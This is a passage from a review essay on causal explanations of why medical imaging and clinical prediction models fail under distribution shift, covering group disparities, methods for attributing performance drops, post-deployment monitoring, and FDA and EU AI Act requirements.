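In the remaining cases, the theory mostly supplied new names. Badgeley and colleagues called the hip model's problem confounding, and their advice to supply the care variables openly was still sound. For building damage, the decisive evidence came from moving buildings, and the exception for floods came from the damage scale. The standard diagrams did not cover dependence between neighbouring plots, which was the main fault in the biomass maps.

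The six diagnoses are an easy test of the theory because each explains a failure that somebody had already found. Drawing the diagram first and correctly predicting which models would fail would be stronger evidence.

### The diagram is an assumption

The entries for S and R come largely from background knowledge, such as how curators assembled COVIDx, because data alone rarely supply them. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, note that observational data generally do not determine a unique causal diagram. For example, any association between two variables is consistent with an arrow in either direction. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, add that data cannot identify a selection diagram because they do not distinguish the selection nodes from one another. Nastl and Hardt faced a milder form of this problem when they had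 to sort features into causal and anti-causal ones by judgement.

A formal diagnosis may only restate what the analyst already believed. This objection matters most when two plausible diagrams call for opposite remedies, as with race and sex in chest X-ray models.

#### Three ways for groups to differ

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, divide an image into features caused by the disease and features that reveal the patient's group. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known. Three kinds of difference between groups can violate this condition:

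- Prevalence disparity: the disease is more common in one group.
- Presentation disparity: the same disease looks different in different groups.
- Annotation disparity: people or programs label the same disease differently in different groups.

Each disparity can come from a direct effect or from selection. In one example of a prevalence disparity involving race, a dataset of skin lesions includes only patients who could get to a dermatology clinic. If access differs by race, the disease rate among patients in the dataset may also differ by race, even if the rates in the population are equal.

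A model trained on a dataset with any of these disparities can gain accuracy by recognising the group. Whether it should depends on whether the disparity will persist where people use the model. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease everywhere, so a model that reads brain scans should use signs of age. But if a program labels chest X-rays from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes on Spanish reports than on English ones, an image model trained on those labels could learn to recognise the scanners at Spanish-speaking hospitals and copy the program's mistakes there. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend identifying the disparity and deciding whether it is legitimate before choosing a method.

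#### One dataset, two opposite remedies

They argue that for any training dataset, someone could construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well but make the same method appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They cite earlier work for this claim and illustrate it with invented examples, but they do not prove it. It is easy to verify in a particular case, however. Suppose a dataset contains these chest X-rays:

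| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With an opacity | 240 | 240 |
| With an opacity and a disease label | 160 | 80 |
| With a disease label but no opacity | 40 | 20 |

On one account, all the labels are correct. The disease is half as common in women (a prevalence disparity), and healthy women's X-rays show an opacity more often than healthy men's, 18% against 10% (a presentation disparity), perhaps because breast tissue overlies the lungs. A woman with an opacity then has a 33% chance of disease, compared with 67% for a man.

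Under the other explanation, the disease is equally common and looks the same in both sexes, but radiologists missed half of the women's cases, which is an annotation disparity. A woman with an opacity then has the same 67% chance of having the disease as a man with one.

Both accounts produce the numbers in the table. A model that can recognise sex will learn to predict 33% for women with an opacity and 67% for men. A method that hides sex from the model will make it predict 50% for both. If the labels are correct, hiding sex replaces the right answer for women with one that is 17 points too high. If radiologists missed half of the cases in women, hiding sex reduces the error for women from 33 points to 17. It makes the predictions for men worse on either account. The model that uses sex would score better on held-out images in both cases, because the test labels would contain any mistakes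 that were in the training labels.

A larger dataset of the same kind wouldn't help, but a small check using outside evidence could. If doctors gave CT scans to the 160 women who had an opacity but no disease label, they would find no disease if the first account is right and 80 cases if the second is. The objection is therefore strong against a diagnosis made from the training data alone, but weaker when an analyst has narrowed the possibilities to two diagrams and can collect evidence that separates them.

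#### How easily models recognise race and sex

The example assumes that a model can identify which group a patient belongs to. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, measured how well networks can do this. On chest X-rays from Stanford and Boston, networks distinguished White from non-White patients with AUCs of 0.936 and 0.951, and men from women with AUCs of 0.980 and 0.986. Groups were harder to identify in other kinds of image; for example, the AUC for recognising sex from photographs of the retina was 0.642.

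They then created an annotation disparity by relabelling a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. For each of 11 combinations of dataset and group, they trained ten disease models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested them all on correct labels. Where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall further the easier the group was to recognise.

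The reason is that a model's prediction is in effect an average over the groups a patient might belong to:

P(y|x) = Σa P(y|x, group a) P(group a|x)

If the image reveals the group, the model can learn a separate rule for the mislabelled group that reproduces the labelling errors. Otherwise, the correct labels from the other group dilute the false ones. Annotation disparities are therefore risky in chest X-rays, which can reveal race and sex, but this doesn't establish that existing chest X-ray models rely on either.

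#### Removing group information

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that training a network to discard information about the group cannot improve its predictions when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. An ideal unrestricted model uses group information only if it helps to predict the label, and in that case discarding it removes useful information.

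To test the effect of a change in distribution, they added each of the three disparities to medical datasets and tested the models on the unaltered versions. Discarding group information helped the disadvantaged group only when the disparity was in presentation and the group was easy to recognise. It gave little benefit with prevalence and annotation disparities, and it generally did harm where the group was hard to recognise.

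This supports the claim that the right remedy depends on the diagram, but it also poses a problem for the theory. *No Fair Lunch* had suggested that removing group information might suit prevalence disparities, and had doubted that presentation disparities had a general remedy. The experimental results were nearly the opposite. The researchers created the presentation disparity by corrupting images, and it may be easier to train a network to ignore corruption than a real difference in anatomy. Even so, knowing the type of disparity was not enough to predict which method would work.

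#### Group differences in current models

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared the performance of 117 chest X-ray models across racial groups, covering 13 findings and nine pretrained networks. The AUC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 models when they pooled the hospitals, but in none when they analyzed Boston or Stanford alone. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so some of the apparent racial differences were probably differences between hospitals, much as hospital differences inflated the pooled AUC for pneumonia.

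False alarm rates did differ between groups within each hospital. Each model used one threshold for everybody. The gap between the groups with the most and fewest false alarms was significant in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston the median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and at Stanford it was 6. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases. Pretraining the networks on racially balanced data left the gap about the same size.

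Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality. In Boston the median difference in AUC was 0.060, and a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, so the study could have missed fairly large differences. Results for sex vary between studies. Rafferty and Rajan report that one of their networks did better on men's X-rays in all three datasets that recorded sex. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant differences in AUC between the sexes at only one of five sources, mostly for enlarged hearts, and those favoured women.

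The pattern of fewer false alarms and more missed cases fits at least two diagrams. A model that recognises a group will give it lower scores if the disease is truly rarer in that group or if radiologists have labelled the disease less often there. If the disease is rarer, the lower scores can be correct, and a shared threshold treats patients with equal risk alike. If the labelling is the cause, the scores are too low, and the hospital should lower that group's threshold or relabel its images. Lotfinia and colleagues sensibly suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model, but a hospital cannot choose the right threshold from error rates alone.

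*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) tried to rule out an annotation problem by comparing how often radiologists disagreed in each group. The rates were similar, and the paper concludes that label noise was probably not a major cause of its model's uneven performance. Similar rates are reasonable evidence against random errors, but only weak evidence against a shared tendency to overlook a disease in one group, because radiologists who all miss the same cases would agree with each other.

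Selection bias makes it even harder to compare groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose data differ. If both diagnosis and group affected who entered the dataset, a model can look well calibrated for each group in the dataset even though the same predicted risk corresponds to different true risks in different groups. They conclude that without assumptions about the selection, neither comparing performance by group nor testing for statistical independence is necessarily valid.

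### Inferring the type of bias from data

Several recent methods reduce how much of the diagram an analyst has to assume, usually by adding data from an experiment.

#### Comparing a trial with records from the target

Lelova and colleagues look for a set of variables that is s-admissible and also meets the backdoor criterion, without drawing a diagram. They use a randomised trial from the source and ordinary records from the target. If z is such a set, then

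P(y|do(x), z) = P\*(y|x, z)

The left side comes from the trial and the right side from the target's records, so the two can be compared directly.

The earlier Los Angeles and New York example shows how this works. Suppose New Yorkers' choice of treatment is unrelated to age or language skill. If the cities differ in age, 30% of older treated patients and 60% of younger ones recover in both the trial and the New York records, so the method would accept age. If the cities differ in language skill, 30% of treated patients with high language skill recover in the trial but 45% in New York, so the method would reject skill. It would accept using no variables, because the overall recovery rate is 51% in both cities. Comparing the cities can therefore distinguish these two cases, which no test on one city's data could do.

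The method assumes that both datasets record the same variables, all measured before treatment, and that confounding in the target never cancels a difference between the populations. It can also need a lot of data. In a test on partly simulated marketing data, no valid set of variables existed. The method correctly rejected the full set in all 20 runs with only 50 people in the trial when the distortion affected 29% of customers, but in only 10 of 20 runs with 1,000 people when it affected 15%. Lelova and colleagues leave selection bias for future work.

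#### Using the size of the bias as a clue

In *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish confounding, selection and failure of transport. They compare a trial with an observational study for each type of patient and treat the difference in outcomes as the bias. Then they check whether the bias is larger for patients whose treatment, outcome or inclusion in the study is harder to predict.

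Suppose income affects both vaccination and health, but nobody recorded it. Among patients for whom income matters a great deal, the recorded variables will predict vaccination poorly and the bias will be large. Among patients for whom it matters little, vaccination will be easier to predict and the bias small. Confounding therefore leaves a different pattern from the other problems:

| Source of the bias | Inclusion harder to predict | Treatment harder to predict | Outcome harder to predict |
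|---|---|---|---|
| An unrecorded factor is more common in one study | No relation | No relation | Larger bias |
| An unrecorded factor affects treatment and outcome | No relation | Larger bias | Larger bias |
| An unrecorded factor affects inclusion and outcome | Larger bias | No relation | Larger bias |
| Treatment and outcome both affect inclusion | Larger or smaller bias | Larger or smaller bias | Larger or smaller bias |

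The proofs assume a valid trial, a single unrecorded binary factor that is unrelated to the recorded variables, and a particular model of how strongly that factor affects different patients. The method also needs background data on people the study excluded.

Demirel and colleagues tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative, where an observational study had suggested that hormone therapy protected against heart disease and a trial found that it increased the risk. Earlier researchers had traced much of the discrepancy to enrolment, which favoured women who had already taken hormones without early harm. The method produced the pattern in the last row of the table, as expected. After Demirel and colleagues corrected the enrolment problem, the relations with inclusion and treatment weakened. When they withheld age and menopausal status, the pattern moved towards the one that indicates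 confounding.

This is encouraging, but matching the last row is an easy test because that row allows almost any pattern in which all three relations are present. The relation with the outcome also did not weaken after the correction. Demirel and colleagues suspect that transport failed too, which would mean that real data can mix several rows.

Both methods concern the effect of a treatment, whereas most of the image models only predict a label. The aid studies are the closest match, but their main problem is measurement error in the predicted outcome, which Demirel and colleagues do not cover.

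#### Relating whole causal models

Populations may also differ in which variables people recorded. *Causal abstraction* studies how to relate causal models that describe a system at different levels of detail. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) applies it to transport, but only where the source and target share the same variables and diagram and differ in mechanisms that the analyst already knows, so it does not cover hospitals that measure different variables.

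Their method learns one map from the source's causal model to the target's, instead of deriving a formula for each question. If no exact map exists, the error of the best approximate one gives a range for the effect in the target. This is useful when the effect is not transportable, or when there are no data from the target at all. However, the analyst must set a limit on how far the mechanisms may have changed. In their experiments, the ranges contained the true effect when the limit was large enough to cover the actual change. In practice, the size of that change may be unknown, and a very cautious limit can make the range too wide to help. The method also still relies on the diagram.

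Combining different variables raises a further problem. *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) examines whether causal reports from separate groups determine the shared model needed to relate them, and cites earlier warnings that partial views need not determine a unique joint model.

### Named variables and pixels

The objection specific to images is that diagrams contain variables such as "drain" and "scanner", while a network receives only pixels. Jones and colleagues' diagrams divide an image into disease features and group features, but the network does not receive these separately. Jones and Glocker say that proving a method has isolated the disease features requires reasonably strong assumptions. A real image may also not divide cleanly, because the same lung tissue can show signs of both disease and age.

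Researchers in causal abstraction are trying to learn suitable variables from raw data. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) builds on work that combines abstraction with networks that map images to simpler summaries. These summaries must keep the distinctions that matter, which the count of risk factors in the earlier example did not. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) acknowledges that choosing which low-level variables to combine takes expert knowledge. In its method, an expert specifies only the treatment and the outcome, and an algorithm finds the other variables needed to estimate the effect. The method has worked on simulated data with linear relationships, which are very different from X-rays.

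The objection matters less for diagnosis than for repair. The diagrams for the six cases mostly represent the image as a single variable, alongside things outside it such as the hospital, the curators' choices or the aid programme. An analyst can therefore place S or R without knowing which pixels reveal the hospital. Repair by graph surgery, however, needs the unstable feature as a separate input.

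Showing that a model relies on a feature also requires identifying that feature and changing it. DeGrave and colleagues could swap text, and Guo and colleagues could move buildings, because both are easy to find and cut out. A scanner's effect on an image is spread across every pixel, so there is no single object to remove.

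## How to test a model that is in use

When a model in use makes too many errors, the cause could be the way its training data were selected, a difference between the source and the target, or reliance on an unstable feature. Four tests help to separate these:

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on consecutive patients at a source hospital | Whether selection distorted its probabilities | Whether it will work elsewhere |
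| Run it on a labelled sample from the target | Whether its predictions transport | Why they fail |
| Change one feature and hold the rest fixed | Whether the model relies on that feature | Whether relying on it is a mistake |
| Match patients with and without the disease on known variables | What the image adds to those variables | How accurate the model is on ordinary patients |

The first test can work with very few patients. In the earlier two-hospital example, among 30 new patients at hospital A whose X-rays show an opacity, about 25 should be sick if the dataset was a fair sample, but only about 14 if curators had left out most of the healthy patients. This comparison isolates the effect of selection only if the hospital has not changed since it supplied the training images. If it has since bought new scanners, an error could come from selection or from the scanners.

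The second test needs a benchmark, because the target's patients may be harder to diagnose. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) uses simulations to compare models trained on the source with ideal predictors for the target. Even the ideal predictors' performance changed as the target population changed. The gap between a model and the ideal predictor for the target is therefore a better measure of failed transport than the model's drop in performance from source to target. By this measure, the Mount Sinai pneumonia network failed much less at the NIH than its drop in AUC suggested.

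The third test needs no labels, so developers can run it before release. Guo and colleagues did this by moving buildings between streets. Badgeley and colleagues used the fourth test on their hip-fracture model.

### One drop traced to its cause

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, followed a drop in accuracy back to a fault in the data. Their model used hospital records to predict which patients would need an unplanned return to hospital after discharge. They trained it at an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1%. The two hospitals serve different populations, so a difference between the patients was an obvious suspect. They investigated in four steps:

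1. They tested whether any sizeable group of patients had lost much accuracy, either because the patients' recorded features had changed or because the relation between features and outcome had. Both tests were positive. One group, 42% of the new hospital's patients, had a 15.4% drop.
2. They tested which variables could explain each change. The number of emergency-department visits came top for both.
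3. A variable that appears in both lists may have changed its meaning, so they checked how each hospital's data had been prepared. The two hospitals had extracted the number of visits differently.
4. They corrected the extraction and repeated the first test. Changed features no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

On a selection diagram, the selection node points to the recorded number of visits, not to the patients' health. Retraining the model at the new hospital might have restored some accuracy, but it would not have removed the inconsistency. The final result covers only changed features, so a changed relation could still have been reducing accuracy. Step 2 also needs a reasonably large sample, because it lists every variable that the data cannot rule out as an explanation.

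Developers can test an image model in the same order. They first check the files and labelling rules, which takes little effort and would have revealed the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's emergency department. If the files are sound, they then test the model on consecutive patients at the source. Wrong probabilities there suggest selection bias, which they can address by reweighting the data or collecting data from the missing patients. If the source results are good, they need labelled images from the target. If the model's sensitivity and false alarm rate there match those at the source, a correction for local prevalence may be enough. If either differs, the developers can alter suspect features one at a time to find out what the model is using.

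### Splitting a drop into parts

Several methods divide a drop in accuracy between changed inputs, P(x), and a changed relation, P(y|x). Suppose a model meets easy and hard cases:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard cases | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy on easy cases | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on hard cases | 70% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 74% |

If we change the mix of cases first, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, so the mix accounts for 10 of the 16 points lost and the changed relation for 6. If we change the relation first, accuracy falls to 88%, so the relation accounts for 2 points and the mix for 14. Both calculations are correct, so the split depends partly on which order we choose.

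Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing source and target on the cases they share. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the source and target, the weight of x in the shared population is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In the example, 36% of the shared population is hard. The model's accuracy on that mix is 86% under the source's relation and 82.4% under the target's. The changed relation therefore accounts for 3.6 points, and the changed mix for the other 12.4. When there are many variables, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and give the most weight to cases it can't confidently assign to either group.

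They tried this on a model that predicted from census data whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment, which suggested a missing variable. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they trained a new model on West Virginia data that included education, it was 70% accurate in Maryland.

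The method also distinguished between two degrees of selection by age. When the training data contained nobody over 25, most of the drop in accuracy came from people unlike those in training, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers had created the problems, so these results test whether the method finds a known cause.

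Cai and colleagues also used the method to explain why a popular remedy failed on satellite images of land use. The remedy trains a network to summarise images so that the summaries look alike in source and target. It reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from a changed relation between inputs and labels, so the network did no better in the target than an ordinary one.

This kind of split can mislead when the disease causes changes in the image. If the disease becomes rarer and nothing else changes, both P(x) and P(y|x) change, so an analyst might look for two problems instead of one. Cai and colleagues note that their method can use the label in place of the inputs, and it then measures the loss due to a change in P(y).

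#### Using the causal diagram

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the drop in performance among the mechanisms in a causal diagram. Each mechanism's share is its *Shapley value*, which is the effect of switching it from its source version to its target version, averaged over every order in which the mechanisms could change. In the example with easy and hard cases, the mix accounts for 12 points of the drop and the relation for 4.

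One test of the method used a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested in the South. Some older patients had been removed from the original training data to create a shift, so age was bound to matter. The model's average squared error rose by 0.0366, and the change in patients' ages accounted for 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%.

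The method requires four assumptions:

- The causal diagram is correct.
- Every variable in it is recorded.
- The mechanisms can change independently.
- Every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source.

An unrecorded hospital would violate the second assumption, and images from a new kind of scanner could violate the fourth. The first assumption matters because Zhang and colleagues show that the same rise in error can come from a change in P(x) if x causes y, or from a change in P(y) if y causes x. The causal direction generally cannot be determined from data alone. For tumour images from five hospitals, they drew the arrow from image to label because pathologists had labelled the images by looking at them, and they attributed most of the drop in performance to changes in the images. If the label meant the tumour itself, the arrow would run from label to image, and the share of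 the drop attributed to each change could differ.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied Shapley values to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. Their data covered 53 patients, four centres and seven annotators. They measured performance by how much a model's outlines overlapped the annotators'.

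| What the researchers changed | Drop attributed to annotation | Drop attributed to the scans |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Imaging centre | 2.6% | 6.5% |

The larger figure is where it was expected both times. But each average is smaller than its standard deviation (5.8% to 9.1%), so the split for any one pair of annotators or centres could easily be wrong. Gordaliza and colleagues say the method still needs testing on artificial data where the true split is known.

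### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Researchers can't cut and paste fluid in the lungs as they can a text marker. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) instead used an image generator to add a disease to a real chest X-ray. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings kept in the study, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of the images.

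The researchers then added one finding at a time to X-rays that had none, and ran the images through existing diagnostic models. In every model, scores also changed for diseases they had not added. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. Ark+ had the smallest such effects, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

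These edits changed more than the intended finding. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show each of the other findings. A higher score for an enlarged heart was therefore often correct. A higher score for a hernia is harder to defend, but the rise could come from the mass, the heart or traces of the editing. Running images through the editor without adding a disease would help to rule out editing traces as the cause. Because percentiles measure rank, a large rise in percentile for a rare finding such as a hernia may also correspond to a tiny change in probability.

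Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on real NIH X-rays together with edited copies. Its AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.901 on new NIH images, compared with 0.766 for an existing model trained only on real NIH images. The gains were smaller on X-rays from Spain, where the AUC for pneumonia rose from 0.664 to 0.675. Removing shortcuts may not explain the whole improvement, because the image generator was trained on X-rays from Boston and so added outside information. The new model also tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, probably because each edited image had only one added finding.

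### Information that a model may not use

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its *representation* or *embedding*, and calculates its answer from them. Researchers often look for shortcuts by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something such as the patient's sex from these numbers. Like the shortcut detectives, a probe can show only that the information is available, not that the network uses it.

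Suppose a representation has two numbers, one that tracks opacities and one that tracks sex, and the model calculates

disease score = 3 × opacity number + 0 × sex number

A probe could identify every patient's sex from the second number, but changing that number would not change the score because its weight is 0. If the weight were 2, the model would rely on sex, but the probe would be just as accurate.

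*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines probes and other methods in a toolkit with more than 20 detectors. On artificial data that contained no group information, three of the detectors falsely detected it every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree removed these false alarms.

A rule that strict can miss real information, however. In chest X-rays from Boston, only five or six of 13 detectors found the patient's sex, although a probe identified it almost perfectly from one network's representation (F1 of 0.99). The probes failed to find race in the clinical data, while some other detectors flagged it. A probe's result alone is therefore not enough to judge a model. Cajas and colleagues warn that finding group information does not necessarily mean that a model relies on it or that it does harm. The toolkit is most useful for choosing which features to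 change in a reliance test.

### Monitoring when labels are late or missing

After a hospital starts using a model, it may wait months to learn whether the predictions were right. Engineers often watch the inputs instead, but the same change in inputs can affect outcomes differently depending on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening can fall because customers are losing interest, or because a database fault has replaced some of their activity with zeros. More customers will cancel in the first case but not in the second.

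They simulated both problems and used two methods to estimate the model's current F1 score without new labels. One method assumes that the customers have changed, and the other that only the records have. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Assume the customers changed | Assume the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
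| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The wrong assumption was worse than assuming that nothing had happened. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the data pipeline so that engineers know which mechanism changed. For a hospital, that would mean logging changes to scanners, software and file formats.

#### When only some patients get a label

Doctors often order a definitive test only for patients the model has flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the model flags 60 of them along with 90 healthy patients. Doctors give a CT scan to everyone flagged and to a random tenth of the others. The scans find the 60 flagged cases and about four of the 40 missed ones, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is 60%. Statisticians call this *verification bias*.

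This is a form of selection bias with an arrow from the model's prediction to R, where R is now 1 for patients with a confirmed diagnosis. The prediction depends only on the image, so P(y|x) is still recoverable, and the predicted probabilities could be checked fairly among scanned patients. Sensitivity has to be corrected by counting each missed case that the scans found as ten, which again gives 60 out of 100. This correction would be wrong if doctors had chosen which unflagged patients to scan by how ill they looked.

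#### When the model changes the outcome

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Doctors respond to a high predicted risk by arranging a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return, so the model can look less accurate as it becomes more useful.

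Suppose 40 of every 100 flagged patients would return without follow-up, and follow-up halves the risk. If doctors arrange it for 90 of the 100, only 22 return. The model's warnings then seem right 22% of the time instead of 40%. Retraining on these records could teach the model that such patients are fairly safe, much as asthma seemed to protect patients in the earlier model of pneumonia deaths.

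If the hospital chose the ten patients without follow-up at random, their 40% return rate is a fair estimate. Otherwise, analysts must assume that the recorded variables explain the doctors' choices and that every kind of patient had some chance of going without follow-up. Feng and colleagues point out that the second assumption is more likely to fail if the model is accurate.

They compared ways of monitoring such a model in simulations where its accuracy suddenly fell. A method that ignored the effect of follow-up was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Of the methods that accounted for this effect, the most sensitive checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients. Random assignment helped only when the change affected patients who received the treatment that doctors chose less often.

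Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Feng and colleagues instead add up the model's shortfalls over time and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. They set the limit to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 10%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that machine-learning researchers have paid too little attention to this kind of monitoring.

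### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to requiring the second test, a labelled sample from the target. Michelle Tarver, who directs its medical-device centre, told a conference that developers must train AI on data reflecting the intended population and should validate it in that population, MedTech Dive reported in April 2026. The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 that also covers monitoring after release, and Tarver said a final version was planned.

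In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. The FDA asks how hospitals and companies measure real-world performance, what prompts them to investigate further and how users affect a device over time. It does not ask about selection into training data, reliance on particular features or matching, and it explicitly proposes no policy.

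The follow-up has mostly dealt with other questions or basic infrastructure. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after release, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on it. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the agency has hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop a surveillance system for AI devices.

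A developer who finds a fault may also need permission to fix it. Under American rules, a company can describe changes to a medical device in a plan beforehand, then make them without a new application if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's 2025 guidance on what these plans should contain for AI devices is not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

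Few AI medical devices have public evidence from prospective studies. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 10 requires suitably representative data that reflect the setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and measures against feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Article 72 requires developers to monitor performance after release. A labelled sample from the target would be natural evidence of compliance with all three articles, but they do not prescribe any of the four tests by name.

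Whether a sample from the target population reveals a shortcut depends on how the developer defines that population. For a pneumothorax model, a sample of everyone who has a chest X-ray could hide reliance on chest drains, but a sample of undiagnosed patients could expose it.
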